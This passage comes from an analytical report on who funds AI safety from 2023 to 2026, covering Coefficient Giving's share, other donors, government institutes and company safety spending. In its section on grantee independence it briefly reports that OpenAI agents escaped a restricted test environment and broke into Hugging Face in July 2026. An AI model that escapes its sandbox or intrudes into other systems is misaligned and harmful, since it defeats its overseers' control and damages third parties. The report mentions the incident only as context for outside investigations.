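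Good Ventures said it had grown too fast. Each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to concentrate on fewer areas that they believed in more strongly. Moskovitz added that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer for him than money. He thought research on digital minds could lead people to believe that AI safety was mainly about machines becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He hoped another donor would fund the research and explain it.

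Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that willingness to study strange questions had attracted much of the field's talent and some of its other large donors, including Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. If he was right, the field would lose more than the withdrawn grants by dropping those questions. Other donors gave more in 2025, which is some evidence against a general loss of interest, but it is unknown how much they would have given otherwise.

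The sharpest dispute was over politics. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy had become unwilling to fund American policy groups even slightly to the right of centre. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser called that an exaggeration. He wrote that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but that the boundaries were fuzzy and Open Philanthropy regularly sent such projects to other donors. He said there were too few promising conservative projects, and that millions of dollars were available for any that appeared.

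Habryka replied that the shortage might itself result from Good Ventures' preferences. People who expect the largest donor to refuse them may never start an organisation, so a grantmaker would not see applications from them. Neither side had data on this.

Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much money Open Philanthropy influenced from donors other than Good Ventures. Habryka guessed about 5%, and Muehlhauser said it was more, particularly for his own team. Open Philanthropy's later figure of 15% for 2024 supports Muehlhauser, although Habryka wanted to discount money that donors would have given anyway. Much of the 15% may also have come from a new fund for reducing lead poisoning, which would not be available to an AI policy group.

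By October 2025 Good Ventures had relaxed some of the restrictions. It was again willing to consider research on digital minds and was open, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

The withdrawals barely affect Open Philanthropy's share. If the withdrawn funding was under 10% of its AI safety giving, it came to less than about $17 million, and continuing it would have raised the 2024 share by roughly two percentage points. The consequences were much larger for organisations in the abandoned areas, which could compete for only 19% to 33% of the field's philanthropic money.

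SFF's main round that year drew many such applicants. One of the round's grant recommenders estimated that organisations without access to Good Ventures' money had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get funded. SFF distributed $19.86 million, above the $5 million to $15 million it had planned.

Over 2024 and 2025 together, Open Philanthropy committed $519 million to AI safety by its own count, between 65% and 73% of philanthropic giving.

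| Year | Open Philanthropy ($m) | Other philanthropy ($m) | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, labelled grants | 63.6 | 24.7 | 72% | McAleese's 2024 table |
| 2024, own statement | 168 | 39–84 | 67–81% | Coefficient Giving; Manifund; McAleese's 2024 table |
| 2025, AI fund's list | 324 | 157 | 67% | Manifund |
| 2025, own statement | 351 | 157–194 | 64–69% | Coefficient Giving; Manifund |
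| 2025, AI and catastrophic-risk funds' lists | 409 | 157 | 72% | Manifund |

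## 2026: giving passes $1 billion while other large donors arrive

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year. That would be nearly three times the $351 million it committed in 2025, and about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other donors' giving seems to be growing faster. Manifund expects them to give about $852 million in 2026, up from $157 million in 2025, though most of the 2026 figure consists of plans and estimates. If both forecasts hold, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 54%.

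### Larger and faster grants

A few very large grants account for much of the growth. One is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026.

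According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving had already awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, so Redwood secured over $106 million from one funder in less than a year. Epoch AI's renewal is more than double what it received in the previous four years.

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for speeding up. One is that it thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking points to rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and the revenue growth of the leading companies. If that timeline is right, safety work that takes years to produce results has to start soon. The same person thinks most of the grants would still be worth making if progress were slower.

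The second reason is that Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so Coefficient Giving concludes that money given now is worth more than the same amount in two years, because it can build organisations able to use the later money well.

Reid uses the same reasoning to explain the $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, and expects Good Ventures' own giving to rise too. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna says that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. A field that depends on that fortune will need other donors at some point, even if the couple never lose interest in AI.

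Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Project Tailwind, which opened in September, is a call for founders of new safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

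Staff time is still the main constraint. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams, or about $23 million per person for the year. The concern about relying on one donor is partly about relying on these few people's judgement, and fewer colleagues now check each decision.

### How firm the $1 billion is

The $1 billion is a forecast, and it is too early to check it against the public grants lists, which omit several of the largest grants. The figure may also include biosecurity, since Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks. But Coefficient Giving reports a separate figure for biosecurity of more than $150 million for the year to September, so the $1 billion is probably for AI alone. If it does include biosecurity, AI safety gets at most $850 million, and Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding falls to 50%.

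Smith reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. But its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year, $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity add up to $2.15 billion, before any money for farm animals. The $2 billion may be a rounded figure, or it may measure money paid out, which would be lower than commitments in a year of large multi-year grants.

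Those multi-year grants probably inflate the share somewhat, as in 2025. Spreading only the Redwood and Epoch grants over their terms would remove about $80 million and reduce the share from 54% to 52%. Spreading Resolution's grant could lower the share more, but its length is not public.

### What the other donors have promised

The $852 million comes from the 1 November edition of Manifund's bulletin. Its figures for each funder are of very different quality.

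| Funder | Expected 2026 giving ($m) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | Manifund's estimate; no list of AI safety grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | Target in hiring materials since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 100 | Plan to give "up to" this much to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | Plan; over $60m mobilised by August |
| SFF | 64 | Main round's recommendations, all causes |
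| Lightcone Commons | 45 | Expected total for the first round |
| AISTOF | 40 | Private communications to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | Manifund's estimate; awards not yet announced |
| BlueDot Impact | 11 | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 10 | One year's part of a €50m pledge |
| Manifund | 8 | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, successor to the LTFF | 4 | Mostly the LTFF's remaining money |
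| Total | 852 | |

Only the table's figures for SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund come mainly from identifiable grants or completed rounds. These four funders account for about $128 million, or 15% of the total.

Longview is the largest doubtful entry after the OpenAI Foundation. It once said it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, which would have made it the field's second-largest funder. More recently, it has said only that the year will be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $60 million to AI safety.

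Astralis's "mobilised" figure may include money raised as well as money granted. Its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants, which would be an odd target if it had already granted that much in 2026. The $40 million figure for AISTOF conflicts with Trace, Manifund's own database, which lists the fund's 2026 giving as $25 million.

The GTR fund is too new for a good estimate of its 2026 giving. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched it in September with a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years. That averages €7 million to €17 million a year, but the fund existed for less than four months of 2026.

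Some of the money in the table goes to other causes. Macroscopic's plan includes animal welfare and work on reason and democracy. About 86% of SFF's money went to AI in 2025, and the same share of this year's $64 million main round would be $55 million. The $64 million excludes three smaller rounds that SFF has run on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, worth $6 million to $12 million in total.

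The table also counts some money twice. The clearest case is BlueDot's $11 million, since Coefficient Giving is a major funder of BlueDot and in September transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot, with money to run it. About $2.8 million of Manifund's total comes from AISTOF, and about $2 million of the LTFF's remaining money went into Lightcone Commons. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) announces a call for proposals worth around $10 million, run with Macroscopic, which could appear in both funders' plans. Removing all of this lowers the total by about $26 million and raises Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

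The overlap matters more to individuals looking for small grants. BlueDot had made about 1,250 grants in 2026 by 1 November, far more than the LTFF ever made in a year. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days. That fills much of the gap the LTFF left. But BlueDot applicants are often applying indirectly for Coefficient Giving's money, as LTFF applicants once were.

The result could change much more if donors give less than planned. If Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences give only as much as in 2025, Astralis stops at $60 million and AISTOF gives $25 million, the other donors' total falls by $275 million, to $577 million, and Coefficient Giving's share rises to 63%. If the OpenAI Foundation also makes no AI safety grants, the share rises to 75%. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since Longview and Macroscopic both said they were expanding.

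### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation accounts for most of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%. Its 2025 share was 69% among the funders in Manifund's table, or 64% with the Future of Life Institute and Astralis added. The 64% figure is the better comparison because the 2026 figures include Astralis, and the two-point difference from 62% is well within the margin of error.

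The $250 million is Manifund's guess. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", with more to come. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. Counting only the $130 million puts Coefficient Giving's share at 58%.

AI resilience is also broader than AI safety. It covers defences against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on AI models clearly belongs in the totals used here, though some of the biological and cyber work would too if it addressed catastrophic misuse of AI. Without a list of grants, nobody outside the foundation can tell how much money goes to each area.

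The OpenAI Foundation's giving outside AI resilience has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local news organisations, to explore how AI could help their communities. This is one reason not to treat the foundation's total commitments, $815 million by late September, as a measure of its AI safety funding.

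A safety nonprofit turned down by Coefficient Giving cannot simply apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application process for AI safety work and has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team. Groups that scrutinise OpenAI might also hesitate to take money from a foundation whose wealth is a stake in the company. For these groups, the 62% figure reflects their funding options better than the 54% figure.

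Coefficient Giving's share therefore probably falls in 2026, but a large fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a new funder whose grants are not yet public. The share would stay at 64% if the other donors gave about $290 million less than their combined estimate of $852 million, a shortfall only slightly larger than the entire amount estimated for the OpenAI Foundation.

### Moskovitz's money in other funds

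Counting funding organisations understates the field's dependence on Moskovitz, because he also pays for grants recommended by SFF. In its main round, SFF recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million (46%) of this, and Tallinn the other $34.10 million.

Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists an expected total of $34.92 million for that round, almost exactly what he is paying in 2026. Nearly all of SFF's growth therefore comes from the donor who already finances most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

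Moskovitz is also helping to fund Lightcone Commons. In his July launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million. He tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, if other funders matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The expected total later grew to about $45 million, and Lightcone Commons had decided the grants by mid-November. A second round is due to close in December and could add to the year's total.

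It is unclear who paid for the growth. At the start of November the platform's website named six funders. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, another small grantmaker, gave about $2 million each, and two individuals had tentatively promised a total of around $300,000. The other two, Tallinn and Moskovitz, supplied over $40 million of the $45 million if nobody else contributed. But two anonymous donors on the July list, with at least $5 million between them, may still have contributed, as may others who were not publicly named.

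Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, Moskovitz's SFF money and $5 million for Lightcone Commons add up to $1,034 million, or 56% of the field. The couple's share is lower than that because other donors supply some of the money Coefficient Giving gives to AI safety. If those donors supply a fifth of it, the same fraction they supplied across all causes in 2025, the couple's share is 45%. The true figure is probably closer to 56%, because outside donors have mostly given to global health.

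Applicants benefit from having different people choose the recipients. SFF and Lightcone Commons both rely on panels of outside evaluators, so a project that Coefficient Giving's staff dislike can still receive Moskovitz's money. Lightcone Commons lets each funder see the evaluations before committing money, and when several want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round.

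Donors still make the final decisions. After announcing its 2026 grants, SFF withdrew one recommendation because its funders objected to the recipient's public statements. The head of the company that runs SFF's process also acknowledged that it had not forwarded some grants that evaluators recommended. The company had earlier said that a panel of outside organisations could veto grants, then corrected this to say that the panel only gave advice. Applicants can now reach Moskovitz's money by more routes, but they still have few alternatives to it.

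### Anthropic's listing and the next donors

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded with the stated aim of prioritizing safety. Moskovitz was also a nonvoting observer on its board. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion in the largest listing ever, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

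The couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If the nonprofit sells the shares to fund AI safety, the money counts toward the philanthropic share only once it becomes grants, as with Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute. The stake could pay for several years of giving at the 2026 rate, but the nonprofit could just as well spend it on malaria or animal welfare.

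Anthropic's other shareholders could become a larger source of money. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

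Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, told Smith that the new wealth could produce around $40 billion of American giving a year. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion.

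Both numbers in that calculation are uncertain. According to TNW, Ransohoff thought the annual total could approach $100 billion if company values doubled and donors gave faster. The total could also be far lower if share prices fell or donors kept their money invested for decades. Private foundations and individual donors often give away less than 10% of their money a year.

There is also no reliable way to predict how much would go to AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a surge of gifts to farm animal charities after a popular technology podcast. Those donors knew AI well but gave that money to a different cause.

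However, if even 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would add $1.85 billion a year, as much as all funders, including Coefficient Giving, are expected to give in 2026. If Coefficient Giving's own giving then stayed at $1 billion, its share would fall to 27% if it directed none of the new money and rise to 77% if it directed all of it.

The second possibility is extreme, but Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large it would become, because each potential donor will decide individually. New donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna whichever channel they used, but less dependent on Coefficient Giving's staff only if they took advice elsewhere.

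### Whether AI wealth compromises the grantees

Many of these grantees investigate or criticise the companies whose shares may soon fund them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

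TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving's next donors will hold shares in the companies that its grantees examine. Grantees might then go easy on those companies to protect their own funding. Even if they did not, outsiders could suspect them of favouring Anthropic or of being too harsh on its rival OpenAI.

A fall in AI shares could also cut many funders' safety budgets at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. If so, having several donors offers less protection than it seems to. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance that leading AI companies would lose most of their value within two years, and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that this might not matter much, since safety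 funding would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. However, share prices could fall for other reasons while the technology kept improving.

Berger defended philanthropic funding, telling Smith that Redwood's work would not exist without it, that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He also rejected the idea that his organisation was "the Anthropic Foundation". His arguments make a good case for philanthropic funding, but they do not show that grantees remain independent when AI shareholders fund them.

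Moskovitz's own position is more awkward. He says that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He criticised the company just as it went public, which is some evidence that the stake has not kept him quiet. But a billionaire risks much less by offending Anthropic than a small nonprofit does by offending its main donor. The couple gave the stake to a nonprofit, so they no longer profit from it personally, but the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's value rises. Outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit funds AI safety groups as long as its name is secret.

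In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a policy for its future investments. It plans to put money into for-profit companies as well as nonprofits, because some important safety and biosecurity work happens at companies. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep the resulting shares, which will go immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. According to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent.

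Choosing the Against Malaria Foundation keeps the investments fairly separate from AI policy, in which the charity has no role. An AI policy group that received the shares would gain from rules that favoured the company. Coefficient Giving expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although the shares may take years to produce any cash and could end up worth little.

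The policy does not cover the couple's earlier investment in Anthropic, or shares held by other donors who give through Coefficient Giving. It therefore addresses the funder's future conflicts of interest more than its grantees' dependence on AI wealth. It also creates a small accounting problem, because Coefficient Giving's payment to a safety company could count as AI safety funding, while the shares it receives in return count as a gift to global health.

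Astralis, a new donor, refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. If it reaches its planned $100 million, that will be about 5% of the field's philanthropic funding in 2026.

The figures below are expected commitments for the whole year. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons count as other philanthropy.

| Year | Coefficient Giving ($m) | Other philanthropy ($m) | Share | Sources |
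|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all plans met | 1,000 | 852 | 54% | Coefficient Giving; Manifund |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 1,000 | 602 | 62% | As above |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation and with other plans unmet | 1,000 | 327 | 75% | As above |
| 2026, all plans met, if the $1 billion includes biosecurity | 850 | 852 | 50% | As above |

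## Counting government money and AI companies' own spending

Open Philanthropy provided 57% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2023 and 69% in 2025. These shares leave out governments, which began putting substantial sums into AI safety in 2023, and AI companies, which employ many of the field's researchers. Including governments lowers the 2025 share to between 55% and 63%. Including companies as well probably lowers it below 40%, though that estimate rests mostly on assumptions.

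### The first public programmes

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for $20 million of research on making machine learning systems safe, split evenly between two fiscal years. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the total, so the public contribution was $15 million.

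NSF wanted rigorous evidence that a system would stay safe in unpredictable conditions. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers. The first awards, which NSF said totaled $10.9 million, went to 11 projects. Two clearly concern generative AI, while several others deal with robots, self-driving cars or power grids.

The shares below include the whole programme, because Open Philanthropy files its $5 million under risks from advanced AI, and it would be inconsistent to count that money but not the government's spending on the same projects. Someone interested only in catastrophic risk might leave most of these projects out.

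In April 2023, Britain announced a much larger sum, £100 million, for a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products like ChatGPT. MacLellan and Ravikumar of Reuters put this at $124.5 million. Much of it was not safety funding. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the taskforce was meant to make Britain competitive in AI as well as promote safety.

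In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and model testing, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI, stayed with other parts of the department. DSIT still cited the full £100 million when it said Britain was providing more money for AI safety than any other country.

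The safety work done in 2023 must have cost far less. When the institute's chair arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher, and by May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). More recently the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has reported £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is at most £660,000 per technical staff member, including the cost of policy staff and research grants. At that rate, 30 researchers would cost about £20 million, or $25 million, for a full year. This estimate is generous for 2023 because the team was smaller then and existed for only part of the year.

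The government also spent £27.7 million on the AI Safety Summit that November, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The summit may have done a lot for AI governance, but the estimates below exclude its cost because it was an event for governments and companies, and no research group could have applied for the money.

### Budgets since 2024

DSIT (2025) gives the institute's budget as £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, enough to maintain its current work. Those four years total £240 million, which matches the figure in Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (June 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Counting all of the new money in 2026, along with that year's £60 million,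 would lower Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 from 54% to 48%.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that explores whether mathematical proofs can guarantee that an AI system will behave safely. Assuming the programme runs for four years, that is about £15 million a year. ARIA's total budget was £184 million in 2025/26, and DSIT plans to raise it to £400 million by 2029/30, but most of that money has nothing to do with AI safety.

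Other governments have spent less. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, about US$7 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million for an American institute in 2024. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law for general-purpose models, offered €9.08 million in 2025 for outside help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute in late 2025.

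The newest American programme is AI Forge, from NSF and the military research agency DARPA. NSF's *AI Forge* lists its subjects as interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach their outputs), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. Safety researchers work on all three, but the programme's stated purpose is national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* says the research could help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster, and an NSF official expected it to advance AI capabilities. It still seems reasonable to count the programme, because its subjects overlap heavily with the research agendas of safety nonprofits.

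DARPA's AI Forge is too new to affect the 2025 figures. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) reproduces a June notice that proposed $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. According to Manifund, a second call for proposals, with awards of about $1.5 million each, closed in November. Ten such awards would total about $15 million, equal to all the public money in NSF's 2023 programme.

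### Research grants, running costs and the external share

Most of the British institute's budget pays for its own staff and testing. Universities and nonprofits can apply only for the money it gives away, which the institute says totals over £15 million. One scheme offered grants for research on how AI affects society, with £8.5 million set aside and £4 million in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes another, worth £5 million, with up to £200,000 per project.

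The table separates the two kinds of spending for 2025, with pounds converted at $1.30. It assumes that the American institute had the same budget as in 2024, and it counts all £15 million of the British institute's grants in one year. Counting the grants this way probably overstates the money available to outside researchers.

| Government programme | All spending in 2025 ($m) | Money for outside work ($m) |
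|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 86 | 20 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 19 | 19 |
| EU AI Office contracts | 10 | 10 |
| US institute | 10 | – |
| Canadian institute | 7 | – |
| Total | 132 | 49 |

Philanthropic giving in 2025 was about $508 million, including $351 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share of external funding is 63% if the total also includes only the $49 million for outside work. Including all $132 million lowers the share to 55%. Both figures fall by three or four percentage points if other philanthropy includes the $37 million from the Future of Life Institute and Astralis.

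These figures count government money by yearly budget but count each philanthropic grant in full in the year the funder decides on it. Counting government money the same way would put the British institute's whole £240 million in 2025, because the government decided on it that June. Adding the European and Australian money would bring public commitments for that year to about $342 million, almost as much as Coefficient Giving's, and the external share would be 41%.

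Yearly budgets are still the better measure. DSIT calls its figures a guide and can move money away from programmes that underperform, so a plan for 2029 is less certain than a signed grant. But spreading Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants over the years they cover would also lower the 55% and 63% figures slightly.

For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts academic funding at $11 million, with $10 million from the NSF programme and about $1 million from elsewhere. Adding this to the $80.3 million from the main philanthropic funders lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 50%. Adding $25 million for the British taskforce's safety work as well lowers it to 40%. Counting the taskforce's full £100 million in 2023 instead would lower it to 21%.

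These calculations count Open Philanthropy's part of the NSF money twice. Removing the duplicate raises the 50% figure by one to three percentage points and the others by less.

### Whether governments overtook philanthropists

Philanthropists have given more to AI safety than governments over the field's whole history, at $415 million to $339 million by one 2026 count. The same source concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but in its figures governments lead only when compared with Open Philanthropy alone, or with all philanthropists in the last few years.

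Even that depends on what the count includes. The count includes $177 million of individual grants from Open Philanthropy, but the yearly totals for 2015 to 2025 add up to about $850 million. It has almost nothing from Open Philanthropy after 2023, when government programmes were multiplying.

The count of government money includes the British taskforce's whole £100 million and all of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million run by the British institute. Some of the Alignment Project's money is not the government's. Manifund lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers. The count also omits some government money, namely the institute's annual budgets after the first £100 million.

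In 2023 governments announced about $140 million, more than the main philanthropic funders' $80 million, so the claim is right for announcements that year. If the British institute already had £66 million in 2024, government announcements that year came to roughly $210 million, close to the bottom of the $207 million to $252 million range for philanthropy. By 2025 philanthropy was well ahead at $508 million, even counting every government announcement in full.

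Government spending on AI safety probably never exceeded philanthropic giving. Governments spent at most about $36 million in 2023, less than half of what the main philanthropic funders gave, and around a quarter as much as philanthropic funders in 2025. They still became a major source of money in those years, and in 2023 and 2024 they announced more funding than any single philanthropic funder gave.

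### McAleese's model of company spending

Spending on company safety teams is harder to count because their budgets are part of much larger ones. McAleese estimated their cost in 2023 by asking how much it would cost to run the same teams as nonprofits. He multiplied the number of safety staff by their typical salary, then by about two to cover other costs.

The multiplier covers payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions, which add about 30% to a salary, as well as offices, travel and computing. McAleese checked the tax returns of two nonprofits and found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He chose a multiplier of two as a rule of thumb.

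| Company | Assumed safety staff | Midpoint as a share of all staff | Cost per person | Estimated spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | 0.7% | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | 1% | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | 15% | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture, a London startup | 5–15 | 48% | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |

His model gives a total of $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying the midpoints by hand gives $30.5 million, so the result does not depend on the model's complexity. Adding his $32 million and the $11 million for academia to philanthropic giving puts Open Philanthropy's 2023 share at 37%, or between 32% and 42% across his range. Also including the British taskforce's safety work lowers the share to 31%.

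The staff numbers are the first weak point. McAleese assumed that about one in seven Anthropic employees worked on safety, but only about one in a hundred at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A difference is plausible, since Anthropic presented itself as a safety company. But if 5% of OpenAI's 1,268 employees had worked on safety, they would have cost $38 million, more than his estimate for all four companies.

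Estimates of AI companies' safety spending depend heavily on whose work counts as safety. OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It began partly as safety research and is now a standard way of making chatbots useful. Counting everyone who works on such training would give a far larger number than counting only people who study how AI might escape human control.

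The multiplier matters less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio lowers the total to $26 million, and Redwood's raises it to $53 million, which is still inside McAleese's range.

Computing is the largest gap. Experiments on the most advanced models can require huge numbers of chips, which few nonprofits can afford, so nonprofit accounts include little of this spending. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low for this reason. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. If the total was worth, hypothetically, $1 billion, the promise came to $50 million a year, more than McAleese's estimate for all four companies. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so the promise can't be used to estimate what it actually spent.

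Another limitation of a replacement-cost model is that it estimates what the work would cost at a nonprofit, while Open Philanthropy's share of total spending should be calculated using what the companies actually paid. The two figures could differ widely if companies pay much higher salaries or let safety researchers use spare chips at little extra cost.

### Company spending in 2025

Repeating the calculation for 2025 requires new guesses because the companies publish too little data. McAleese's midpoints imply about 60 safety researchers in 2023, and a reasonable assumption for 2025 is 300. At the proportion he assumed for Anthropic, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 150 safety researchers, which leaves 150 for all the other companies.

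Assuming a cost of $1 million per person, twice a salary of $500,000, also seems reasonable. The British institute has up to about $860,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, including money for outside grants and policy work. Companies compete much harder for researchers, so they presumably pay more.

The table adds company spending to $508 million of philanthropy and $132 million of government money.

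| Assumption about companies in 2025 | Company spending ($m) | Coefficient Giving's total share |
|---|---|---|
| No change from McAleese's 2023 estimate | 32 | 52% |
| 300 researchers at $1m each | 300 | 37% |
| Same, plus $300m of computing | 600 | 28% |
| Same, plus $1bn of computing | 1,300 | 18% |

The share in the first row is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that safety teams stopped growing while their companies expanded rapidly. The second row is a better central guess, but it leaves out most of the cost of experiments on large models. Coefficient Giving's share would be below a quarter only if companies had spent more than about $760 million on safety, which is possible if a generous portion of their computing counts as safety spending.

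The total share was therefore 37% in the central calculations for both 2023 and 2025, though the 2023 one leaves out the British taskforce. The match is partly a coincidence of the assumptions used, so it is weak evidence of whether Coefficient Giving's role grew or shrank. The 2025 share would be 42% if company teams had 200 people and 31% if they had 500.

### Company money for outside researchers

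AI companies also fund outside researchers. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety fund of over $10 million. OpenAI announced $10 million of its own grants that December. McAleese's estimate of Open Philanthropy's share for 2023, 37%, includes neither, and counting both in that year would lower it to 32%.

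These programmes have not always lasted. The Forum's fund made its most recent grants in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down, according to Manifund. OpenAI's grants came from the same effort as its Superalignment team, which the company disbanded five months later.

Newer programmes often offer services instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, for safety research on models that anyone can download. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI companies, committed $5 million in September 2026. Its awards can pay for researchers' time and for experts from Mercor's platform. Small startups can apply only if they do not sell AI training data.

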